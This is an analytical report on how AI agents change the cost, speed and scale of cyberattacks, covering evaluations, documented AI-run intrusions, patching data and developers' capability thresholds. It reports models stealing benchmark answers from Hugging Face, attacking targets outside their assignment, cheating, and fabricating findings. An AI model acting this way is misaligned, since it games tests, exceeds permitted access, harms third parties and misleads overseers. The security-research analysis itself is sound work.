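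Irregular's later tests of GPT-6 Astra partly address the objection about size. Astra found and exploited a flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which limits what a compromised part of the browser can reach. A complete attack would normally have to get past the sandbox too.

### Replacing patience

*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* similarly claims that nobody could design a better problem for an AI agent than exploitation. A frontier model's training already covers the documented types of flaw and vast amounts of source code. Much of the remaining work is matching those types to code and then checking whether an attacker can reach the flaw.

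Feedback makes a large difference to whether many attempts can replace skill. According to *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, people in 2025 mostly asked a chatbot to read a file and report any bugs, and the reports were usually worthless. An agent can run its exploit, see what went wrong and improve it. The essay concludes that "tedious" defences, which mainly add laborious steps to an attack, are useless against agents.

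Defences that rely on attackers giving up still have some value, since the scenario in which Heelan combined the most protections also needed the most tokens. But they have lost most of that value if an agent can get past them for $150. Heelan's exploits all used gaps in the protections that human experts already knew about, which is also how human experts normally work. The experiment is therefore good evidence that tokens can replace patience, but weaker evidence that they can replace original insight.

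An exploit developed offline is also reusable. One of the zero-days Astra found was in a widely used database system and affected several release lines, including the latest. A $150 exploit that worked on 1,000 installations would cost 15 cents per installation, plus the cost of reaching them. It would keep working on each installation until the maintainers issued a fix and the user installed it.

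### When a failed attempt can end the attack

Heelan also distinguishes problems that an agent can solve offline from those it can only solve in the real environment. An attacker with a copy of a program can crash it a million times in private. But they can't rehearse a whole intrusion this way, because some of the search has to happen on the victim's network, where a wrong action may get them thrown out.

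Heelan puts four tasks in this group: getting into a network, moving between its machines, keeping access and stealing data. The QuickJS experiment provides little evidence about any of them, as Heelan acknowledges. There is direct evidence for the prediction that tokens will limit exploit writing, but extending that prediction to whole intrusions is largely speculation.

Heelan suggests looking for signs of progress on live tasks in the market for agents that replace site reliability engineers, the people who keep large online services running. These agents face a similar problem, because an agent that deletes the company's main database can't continue its search for a fix.

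A simple model shows what detection does to repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, gets the attacker permanently shut out with probability *d*, and otherwise changes nothing. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, then:

$$\text{chance of eventual success} = \frac{p}{p+d}$$

Without defenders, *d* is zero and even a weak agent eventually succeeds. The table shows the two invented agents from the discussion of skill scores, one strong and expensive, the other weak and cheap, when each attempt has a 10% chance of ending in a permanent lockout.

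| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 2% | 50% |
| Cost per attempt | $2 | $150 |
| Eventual success against one target, no defenders | near certain | near certain |
| Eventual success against one target, with defenders | 17% | 83% |
| Targets needed per success, with defenders | 6 | 1.2 |
| Cost per success, with or without defenders | $100 | $300 |

In the last row, detection uses up targets but doesn't raise the cost per success in this model, because an attacker who has been shut out of a target also stops spending on it. A criminal who will take any victim can move on to the next one and may still prefer the weak agent. A spy who wants one ministry's files has a 17% chance with the weak agent and 83% with the strong one, and spending more money doesn't improve either figure.

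The model overestimates the attacker's chances because it leaves out how defenders respond after catching an intruder. They can warn others, block the machines the attack came from and fix the flaw it used, which raises *d* for the attacker's later targets. Heelan notes that one detection can ruin an entire operation.

Long attacks also give defenders more chances to detect them. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 1% risk of detection, an agent would finish unnoticed 72% of the time. At 5% per step, that would fall to 19%. A small improvement in stealth can therefore help an attacker more than many extra attempts.

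### Tests without defenders

Few evaluations measure *d*. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, reports that models now score above 80% on several well-known hacking benchmarks, but that nearly all those scores come from an agent working alone. It presents 466 matches between agents as an alternative.

Even Zero Energy had automated security controls but nobody responding to them, so Thesis9 notes that the Astra models' success there can't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network. The simulated company also had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the agents fewer ways in but less to search. In the next version, AISI plans to test agents that start outside the network separately from agents that already have a foothold.

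Irregular tested evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, in a set of 22 short challenges. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. The set is small, but evasion had by far the most room for improvement. If larger tests confirm the pattern, models are getting better at searching much faster than at going unnoticed.

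Agents also do things nobody asked for. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 samples where the instructions didn't mention internet access. An explicit ban cut this to 2 of 500. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular found that this model broke instructions too. Such detours waste tokens, and on a monitored network they also give defenders another chance to catch the agent.

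How much defenders matter varies between organisations. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had its human red team attack a water company and a government body at the same time, using the same methods. The water company's staff took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). At the government body, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded.

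Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the water company stopped those attempts from going further. IntelFusions adds that the red team still gained control of both organisations' Windows networks. That may be weak evidence about real intruders, since exercises like this often let the testers carry on after they are caught.

Two organisations are too few to estimate how often defenders respond. But if many organisations resemble the government body, an attacker with a long list of targets will find plenty where *d* is close to zero. The exercise also illustrates why stealth is hard to automate. The red team read the security staff's email to find out whether anyone had noticed the attack. An agent can quickly and reliably test an exploit by running it, but it has no such check for whether it has been detected.

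### Hard targets

Heelan asked AI companies and government institutes to spend very large numbers of tokens attacking real, well-defended software, and to publish the results even if they found nothing. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark comes closest to meeting this request so far, although its assessment of Astra doesn't report how many tokens the model used.

Each challenge has a fixed goal and a fixed starting point, and the agent proves its success by recovering a hidden string. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is, because nobody planted a flaw. Irregular instead predicts the difficulty from features such as the complexity of the software and how closely experts have already examined it. In September 2026 it reported these results:

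| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra's improvement is large, but the difficulty predictions look unreliable. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well at every level below Elite.

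The zeros in the Elite row show that Astra can't reliably break such targets, but they don't rule out occasional success. The other percentages imply that fewer than 30 of the 226 challenges were in that band. A model with a 5% chance of solving each one would still solve none of them at least a fifth of the time.

Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, but the model later solved AISI's Zero Energy. These findings are compatible because a network has many parts and an attacker needs only one usable combination of mistakes, whereas a single product that experts have examined for years may have very few left to exploit. Astra also had more initial access to Zero Energy than AISI intended.

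The newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in about a third of the time, so the Elite result may not last. Checking this would require running the old and new models during the same period. Irregular warns against comparing runs from different months, because a flaw unknown in June may be public by September.

There is some evidence that solving hard tasks takes better models rather than more attempts. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its true chance of success may not be zero. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes private challenges that were unsolvable under its test conditions until newer models arrived. Constantin also reports that on Zero Energy the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which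 AISI had not seen on its ranges before. An agent that only repeats known techniques can't replace these abilities by making more attempts.

However, an attack may require great skill only the first time. Irregular notes that an intrusion method that once required elite skill can become routine after the necessary tools appear. A strong agent or a human expert could solve a hard problem once, and weaker agents could then repeat the solution on thousands of targets.

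### Is finding flaws becoming a commodity?

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* gives reasons to doubt that finding flaws is a commodity, where anyone can buy more at a steady price and the choice of model hardly matters. Its benchmark has 100 private web challenges in which agents get no source code or hints. A challenge counts as solved only if the agent proves all four stages of the attack.

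On November 25, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved the most challenges, 22, followed by Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. Hy4 Flash had the lowest cost per solved challenge, $1.24, but solved only nine. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 17 of its 21 on the first attempt, so further attempts added only four. These agents seem to have failed mostly because they lacked ability rather than because of bad luck.

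BB Arena also sells hacking challenges to companies that train AI models, so it benefits if its challenges look hard. Its list omits Anthropic's newest models. Other firms have the opposite incentive. Booz Allen, a US government contractor that sells cyber services, claims in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that a leading model can carry out a full attack on a real network by itself, and that testing models in isolation understates the risk.

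Three companies' models each solve about a fifth of the challenges, with nearly equal scores, which suggests that this level of capability is roughly a commodity. No model on the list solves the other four-fifths, however much a buyer spends.

### Where skill scores go wrong

A skill score is most likely to understate risk where an attacker can search offline, check results automatically and use them against many targets, and most likely to overstate it where defenders can stop the search. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

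| Task | Automatic check? | Can the attacker work offline? | Likely error in a skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding crashes in neglected software | Yes | Yes | Understates |
| Writing exploits for known flaws | Yes | Yes, with a copy of the software | Understates |
| Finding flaws in live websites without their source code | Often | Rarely | Could be either |
| Breaking the most heavily examined products | Yes | Yes | Small, until a better model arrives |
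| Moving through a well-monitored network | Partly | No | Overstates |
| Staying hidden for months | No | No | Overstates |

Some tasks can move between rows. In one of Irregular's phone challenges, Astra turned part of a live task into an offline one by testing its exploit on its own data before using it on the target. An attacker who can get a copy of the victim's software can often do the same, which leaves fewer steps where a mistake would be noticed. Rehearsing against the victim's security staff is much harder.

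## Has speed changed the outcome of real attacks?

AI agents have made some real attacks much faster and have let a few people attack dozens of organisations at once. It is less clear that this has caused more harm. The best-documented cases come from AI companies monitoring their own models, and nobody knows what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. Industry-wide figures show attackers exploiting flaws earlier, but most of that shift happened before agents could run an attack.

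### The first reported campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes works for the Chinese state. In September 2025 the group was using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work, at times carrying out several operations a second. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

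People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from studying a target to attacking it. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Even with the shortest run and the longest review, one person could supervise six such tasks at once. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the campaign would have taken about ten people without the AI.

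Klein added that people had done the hardest part, building the software that directed the agents. The operators also had to check the agents' results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts complained that they couldn't check the account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations tell whether the same attackers have hit them. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* raised the same problem. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared such traces privately.

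Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, made a more relevant criticism, which is that the report doesn't separate the tasks that AI sped up from those that standard hacking tools could have done. The report is good evidence that an agent did most of the work, because Anthropic could see the group's requests. But a well-funded state group might have broken into a handful of 30 targets without the agent, so the report is weak evidence that the agent led to more break-ins.

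### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they aren't typical of misuse.

| Attackers | Scale and time | Human role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | More than 40 organisations in about 34 hours | AI agents did nearly all the work | More than 2,100 sets of access credentials stolen |
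| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, another break-in | About three hours | Operators often set only general goals | Full control of the victim's cloud systems |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in about four days | A person set the targets | Never reached the goal, an unreleased Claude model |
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations | People mainly adjusted the AI's workflows | Mail stolen from at least eight organisations |
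| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 organisations | People built the tools and stepped in during break-ins | Personal data stolen, and over a dozen possible zero-days found in a month |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | One month | One person directed the agents | At least four websites breached and about 140,000 records stolen |

The attack on 30 AI companies shows how little scale can achieve when the attacker wants one particular thing, in this case an unreleased model. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes to it, and all failed. The ShinyHunters affiliates, who could profit from almost anyone's data, did much better. But part of their scale came from breaking into a software supplier whose systems held data on about 200 customers, and the group was known for large thefts before it used agents.

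Anthropic estimates that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, especially for the lone hacktivist, but Anthropic sees only the use of its own models. It also can't tell from its records how many similar campaigns failed early or went unnoticed.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the system carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI ran the attack from beginning to end. The company recovered a log of more than 17,000 events, an average of about one every ten seconds if they were spread over 48 hours.

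The attackers were OpenAI's own models. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on a hacking benchmark, with their usual refusals reduced. The models looked for the benchmark's answers and took them from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI later added in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra was not involved.

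Hugging Face found that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials but did not tamper with anything public. The damage may have been small mainly because the models were searching only for test answers. Human attackers with the same access might have stolen far more or demanded a ransom.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, but its techniques were not. This understates the models' skill, because OpenAI reports that they found and used zero-days during the attack. The incident shows that agents can attack a real company without human direction, but not what speed alone would have achieved.

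### Earlier attacks and slower patches

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, measures "time to exploit" as the gap between the release of a fix for a flaw and the first known attack using that flaw. The number is negative if the attack comes first. According to *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), the average was 63 days in 2018–19, 44 in 2020, 32 in 2021–22, 5 in 2023 and −1 in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025.

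The average time from a fix's release to exploitation can be negative even if some attacks come after the fix. It can also fall because attackers use more zero-days, even if they take as long as before to exploit flaws that already have a fix.

Patching takes much longer. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) tracks how organisations handle flaws that CISA lists as already exploited by attackers. In 2025 they fully patched only 26% of the listed flaws found on their systems, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

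The main reason seems to be the amount of work. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) uses more than a billion patching records from the security company Qualys. The number of cases, each a listed flaw on a particular system, rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, while the median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at 9 days. That is much shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because an organisation must close every case of a flaw to patch it fully. Qualys sells vulnerability management tools, so it has an interest in the conclusion that people can't keep up, but Verizon interprets the data in much the same way.

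### Why arriving before the patch matters

The same exploit can do more harm if the attacker uses it sooner. In Verizon's data, 60–70% of cases were still open a week after CISA listed the flaw, and 35% were open after four weeks. If 1,000 systems share a flaw, an attacker who arrives before the patch finds all 1,000 open, one who arrives after a week finds 600 to 700, and one who arrives after four weeks finds about 350. These figures are rough because the data counts time from the CISA listing, not from the release of the fix.

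Having an exploit early helps an attacker only if they can break into the additional systems that are still unpatched. A group that can break into five systems a day would get through 140 in four weeks, and 350 would still be unpatched at that point. At 100 a day, it could break into 700 in the first week, before most owners had patched. Agents could therefore matter more by raising the number of systems an attacker can handle than by producing the exploit a few days sooner. If an attacker has the exploit before the patch exists, getting it even earlier gives them more time but no new targets.

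### How much of the change is due to AI?

Time to exploit fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that fall happened by 2023. Agents that could run an attack did not exist then, so they can't explain most of the fall. This makes it hard to accept Verizon's claim in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that AI is shrinking the window for defence from months to hours. Verizon acknowledges in the same announcement that its 2025 data predate the latest models.

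Criminals have also become faster by organising themselves better. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to another group. Kutscher reports that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly prepares everything for the second. Mandiant does not consider the breaches of 2025 a direct result of AI.

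The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. AI may have contributed to the increase, but its effect can't be separated from that of better detection or more attackers using the count alone.

Records of what attackers ask AI to do are more direct evidence. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) describes Verizon's analysis of 793 people or groups that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical technique they asked about already appeared in 55 known pieces of malware, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved rare techniques. Verizon concludes that AI mainly automates and scales up attacks that defenders already know how to detect. In a similar set of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic (2026) found that high-risk attackers now differed from the rest in how they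 organised the AI's work rather than in their technical skill.

These records support the idea that AI has mostly provided throughput uplift. But they only show what people asked for, so we can't tell from them how many victims those people reached. They also leave out anyone who used another company's model or avoided a ban.

Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. Sophos (2026) finds from its own casework that AI is making familiar attacks faster, but that evidence of entirely new types remains limited. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn. Neither source compares similar attackers with and without agents, so neither can measure how much harm the extra speed has done.

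### What else limits attackers

Criminals still have to turn access into money. Verizon found ransomware in 48% of breaches, up from 44%, but 69% of victims didn't pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. If agents double the number of break-ins, criminal income may rise by much less. The harm could double, though, because a victim who refuses to pay may still lose weeks of work.

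Working out which stolen data is valuable can also slow attackers down, but agents already do some of this work. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sorted the stolen data by its value to the spies, and the operators mostly reviewed the results.

Fast attackers can still be caught, and working quickly may leave more evidence. One ShinyHunters affiliate in Anthropic's report ran a large automated operation but left parts of it exposed. Skilled attackers can be caught too. Munera notes that two former incident-response professionals received four-year US prison sentences in April 2026 for ransomware attacks. There is too little data to tell how much fear of arrest deters attackers in general, especially those who work for a state.

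Espionage groups often have little use for speed. Kutscher reports that they went unnoticed in a network for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all intrusions.

### Faster defenders

Defenders can use the same tools. Hugging Face detected its intruder with the help of AI, then used agents to analyse the attack log in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, so it had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI says it also noticed the activity internally, but Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* (2026) cites a Reuters report that this took a week.

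Patching is harder to speed up. The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average, but each organisation then has to test the fix, approve it and find a time to install it. In 2025, defenders closed 63.7 million cases by patching flaws before CISA listed them, 30% more than in 2024. The share of all cases closed this way still fell from 17% to 12%, because the total grew faster. Verizon suggests that any process that depends on human approval may have a speed limit. AI-driven discovery will probably give defenders more to patch, since thousands of the flaws Claude has found are still unfixed.

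In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to patch high-risk flaws quickly and put off lower-risk ones. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that the agency cited AI's effect on the number of flaws found and the time available to fix them. Some deadlines are as short as three days (*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, 2026), which is very ambitious when most cases are still open after a week.

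Patching the riskiest flaws first makes sense if attackers also have limited time. Verizon found that the longer attackers have left a flaw alone, the less likely they are to return to it soon. The probability roughly halves by 30 days and keeps falling for about a year. Verizon's explanation is that attackers can develop and maintain only so many exploits at once. It warns that AI could remove that limit, in which case the old flaws that defenders have put off patching could become dangerous again.

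## How do current thresholds treat speed, scale and cost?

Six large AI developers have published capability thresholds for cyberattacks. None of these thresholds includes a number for how many attacks a model makes possible, how fast, or at what price. Most depend on how little skill the attacker needs, how much of an attack the model can carry out alone, or how well protected the target is. The clearest exception is OpenAI's High level, which concerns obstacles to attacking on a larger scale, though OpenAI still used tests of skill to decide whether a model had reached it.

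### What the companies count

The Frontier Model Forum collected the six companies' thresholds as of January 2026. OpenAI was still using the same definition of Critical in September, but Anthropic has replaced the policy it had in January. The last column below is an interpretation.

| Company and level | What the model can do | What the threshold mainly counts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Help to the less skilled |
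| Anthropic (January 2026) | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Sophistication |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Amount of harm |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a well-protected company network from start to finish | Autonomy, hard targets |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them | Hard targets, speed |
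| Meta, Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams | Scale |
| Microsoft, High | Give attackers of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Help to the less skilled |
| Microsoft, Critical | Help a low-skilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities, or an expert, well-funded one beat hardened targets in new ways | Help to attackers, hard targets |
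| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks | Scale, autonomy |
| OpenAI, Critical | Exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or attack hardened targets with new strategies | Hard targets, autonomy |

Google DeepMind's wording most easily allows many small gains to be added together. Expected harm is the harm an attack would do multiplied by its probability, so the total rises if attacks become more numerous or more likely. But the threshold covers only "high impact" attacks and doesn't quantify "severe".

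Meta's Cyber 2 level requires the model to exploit a flaw before defenders find and patch it. The level sets no time limit, so the speed required depends on the defenders. Cyber 3 is about scale, but it covers fraud and scams rather than break-ins. Microsoft puts partly automated, low-level phishing at Medium, below both levels in the table. A model that increased such phishing a thousandfold would probably stay at Medium unless Microsoft judged the result "highly disruptive".

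Thresholds for autonomy take some account of scale. The Forum gives scale and speed as reasons to worry about fully automated attacks, which could run continuously against many targets without waiting for a person. But autonomy is only a rough guide to the volume of attacks. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the group attacked roughly 30 organisations even though people approved the main steps. And an agent that needed no supervision would not produce many break-ins if each one cost $50,000.

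Companies have a practical reason to base thresholds on abilities instead of risk. A limit on risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, would account for the number of attacks. The Forum considers such limits the most direct measure but difficult to apply, because nobody can estimate the risks reliably. A developer can test in a laboratory whether a model writes a working exploit, but not how many people will use it to attack someone. This difficulty doesn't explain why the thresholds leave out cost per success, which evaluators such as AISI and Irregular already measure.

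### Scale in OpenAI's High level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations. OpenAI says it is concerned that such a model could greatly increase the volume of existing kinds of attack. That is throughput uplift, though the automation may also give some attackers abilities they lacked.

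OpenAI's concern shifts from the quantity of attacks at High to their difficulty and novelty at Critical. OpenAI argues that novel operations generally pose the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. A model that has already reached High could therefore become a hundred times cheaper to run without getting any closer to Critical.

Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI does take cost into account. It tracks a category of risk only if AI would make possible an outcome that existing tools can't achieve, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". By that standard, AI could create a new risk by making a familiar attack cheaper, but OpenAI doesn't say what cost or scale would be enough.

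The tests for High did not measure scale either. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had assessed that level with its internal CTFs and with CVE-Bench, a benchmark of publicly known vulnerabilities, but has retired both because the newest models score too well on them. Such tests can show that a lack of skill no longer holds attackers back. They provide much less evidence about whether price or staff time does, and a model could remove those bottlenecks without any change in its score.

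OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with laws in California and the European Union, divides cyber risk into three tiers. OpenAI calls these tiers "measurable thresholds", but none has a figure for cost, speed or volume. Tier 1, the lowest, covers help with known methods, and its examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations. Tier 2 largely repeats the High level, and its examples combine a greater volume of attacks with technical novelty. A model that increased the volume of familiar attacks without doing anything new could arguably belong in either tier.

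### Questions the Forum leaves open

Companies set their thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help from a model, but the Forum says they have not agreed on what those words mean. Each developer decides for itself, which makes the decisions hard to compare. Even if the gains RAND's trial found for novices were certain, one company could reasonably call them significant and another could disagree.

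The Forum also asks whether companies should add up small gains across many attackers, or count only the help a model gives a single attacker attempting something large. If a model let each of 10,000 criminals do an extra $1 million of damage, the total would be $10 billion, but an evaluator who studied any one of them would see a modest improvement.

Existing definitions of serious harm tend to focus on single large attacks. OpenAI's legal framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". Each of the 10,000 criminals would fall far below those figures. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates nearly $50 billion in added harm from high-volume attacks, which would still fall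 short of that threshold.

The Forum notes that most thresholds concern people with little skill, even though expert, well-funded groups may be able to do the most harm. It suggests that these groups may gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms. Microsoft's Critical level, however, explicitly includes expert attackers.

AI may make experts much faster while adding little to their skill. In Hack The Box's contest, AI teams' speed advantage was largest at the elite level, which is weak evidence of this. A threshold based only on whether novices catch up with experts would miss such a gain.

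The Forum adds that there is limited agreement on what counts as good security, although several thresholds depend on the target being "hardened" or "patched". It is also unclear how much evidence a company needs before it decides that a model has reached a threshold. The Forum recommends combining several kinds, and lists five abilities to look for:

- planning attacks
- finding a novel zero-day exploit
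- developing complex malware
- gaining greater access within a system
- attacking a hardened target autonomously

An evaluator could check all five without recording how often the model succeeds or what each success costs.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold, based on internal tests from the previous few days and experts' assessments. On September 1, after more testing, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. It released Astra two days later as its first model at that level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

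The decision mattered because a High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, while a Critical one also needs safeguards during development. In August, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. When it released the model, it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

OpenAI reported a good deal about the effort behind its results:

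| Evidence | Result for Astra | Attempts, tokens or time |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in V8 | 100% | Credit pooled over five attempts at each flaw |
| ExploitGym: 869 known flaws in various software | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Success rate at different numbers of tokens, up to a cap |
| SRE-Bench: 262 challenges made from 19 programs, without source code | 99.2% within four attempts | About a quarter of the tokens Sol used |
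| A widely used browser | Working attack on the official release | 29 hours for a less protected version, then 12 more |
| The core of an operating system | Working attack | Within 12 hours |

The ExploitBench score is the least informative. Astra received full credit for a flaw if any of its five attempts ended in full control, so the 100% score doesn't measure how often a single attempt works. Contamination may also have inflated the score. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and exploited a different known one.

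The last two rows are the most relevant to the threshold. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. The browser attack also got past the sandbox, a protection that Irregular had switched off in its own browser test. These results are strong evidence that Astra could find and exploit zero-days in well-protected software without human guidance.

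The evidence is weaker that Astra could do so in "many" such systems, as the definition requires. OpenAI describes only these two successes in detail and does not say how many attempts or targets failed. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. Astra also solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, though there were only seven.

The disagreement may be partly due to the lack of a shared definition of "hardened". OpenAI uses the word for the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, but doesn't explain in its system card how Irregular's "fully hardened" targets differ from them. Given that uncertainty, treating Astra as Critical was the cautious choice, and Astra's later success on Zero Energy makes that decision easier to defend.

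The written account of the cyber tests contains only one cost figure, a relative one. Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. Astra also solved about 2.5 times as many of the FrontierCyber challenges. If the estimate includes failed attempts, the higher solve rate alone could account for most of the saving. OpenAI gives no dollar cost for the browser or operating-system attack, and time in hours is a poor substitute because a user can run many copies of a model at once.

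OpenAI emphasised that Astra used tokens much more efficiently than Sol, but efficiency is not part of either condition for Critical. Astra would still have met the definition if it had cost ten times as much to run, and Sol would have stayed at High if OpenAI had made it a hundred times cheaper without improving its skill. The framework has no level above Critical, so later models could make the same attacks far cheaper without crossing another threshold.

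That may change. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules.

### How Anthropic judges its models

Anthropic's threshold in the Forum's table comes from version 2.2 of its policy. On February 24, eleven days after the Forum published its report, Anthropic replaced that version with what it calls "a comprehensive rewrite" (Anthropic, 2026).

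The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a table with four kinds of threshold. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research. None concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic may still have a cyber threshold elsewhere, because it handles legal requirements, such as California's, in separate compliance documents.

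Anthropic's system cards, which describe the tests of each new model, discuss cyber ability separately from the risks in this policy. In September, Anthropic said Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Both matched or beat Claude Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests, and Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations in the card. The most recent card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also has a cyber section separate from the policy's risk evaluations, as shown by the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

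Comparing a model with earlier ones avoids having to define "significant" uplift, but it shows only which model is stronger, not whether either is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. If each model is only slightly better than the last, these comparisons might never cause alarm. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about biology, where Anthropic does have thresholds, and asks what higher score would have triggered the next threshold. He says such judgements come down to "vibes", though he thinks most of them have been good.

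Anthropic does restrict cyber use in practice. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cyber safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. These restrictions may protect the public better than a precise threshold backed by weak safeguards.

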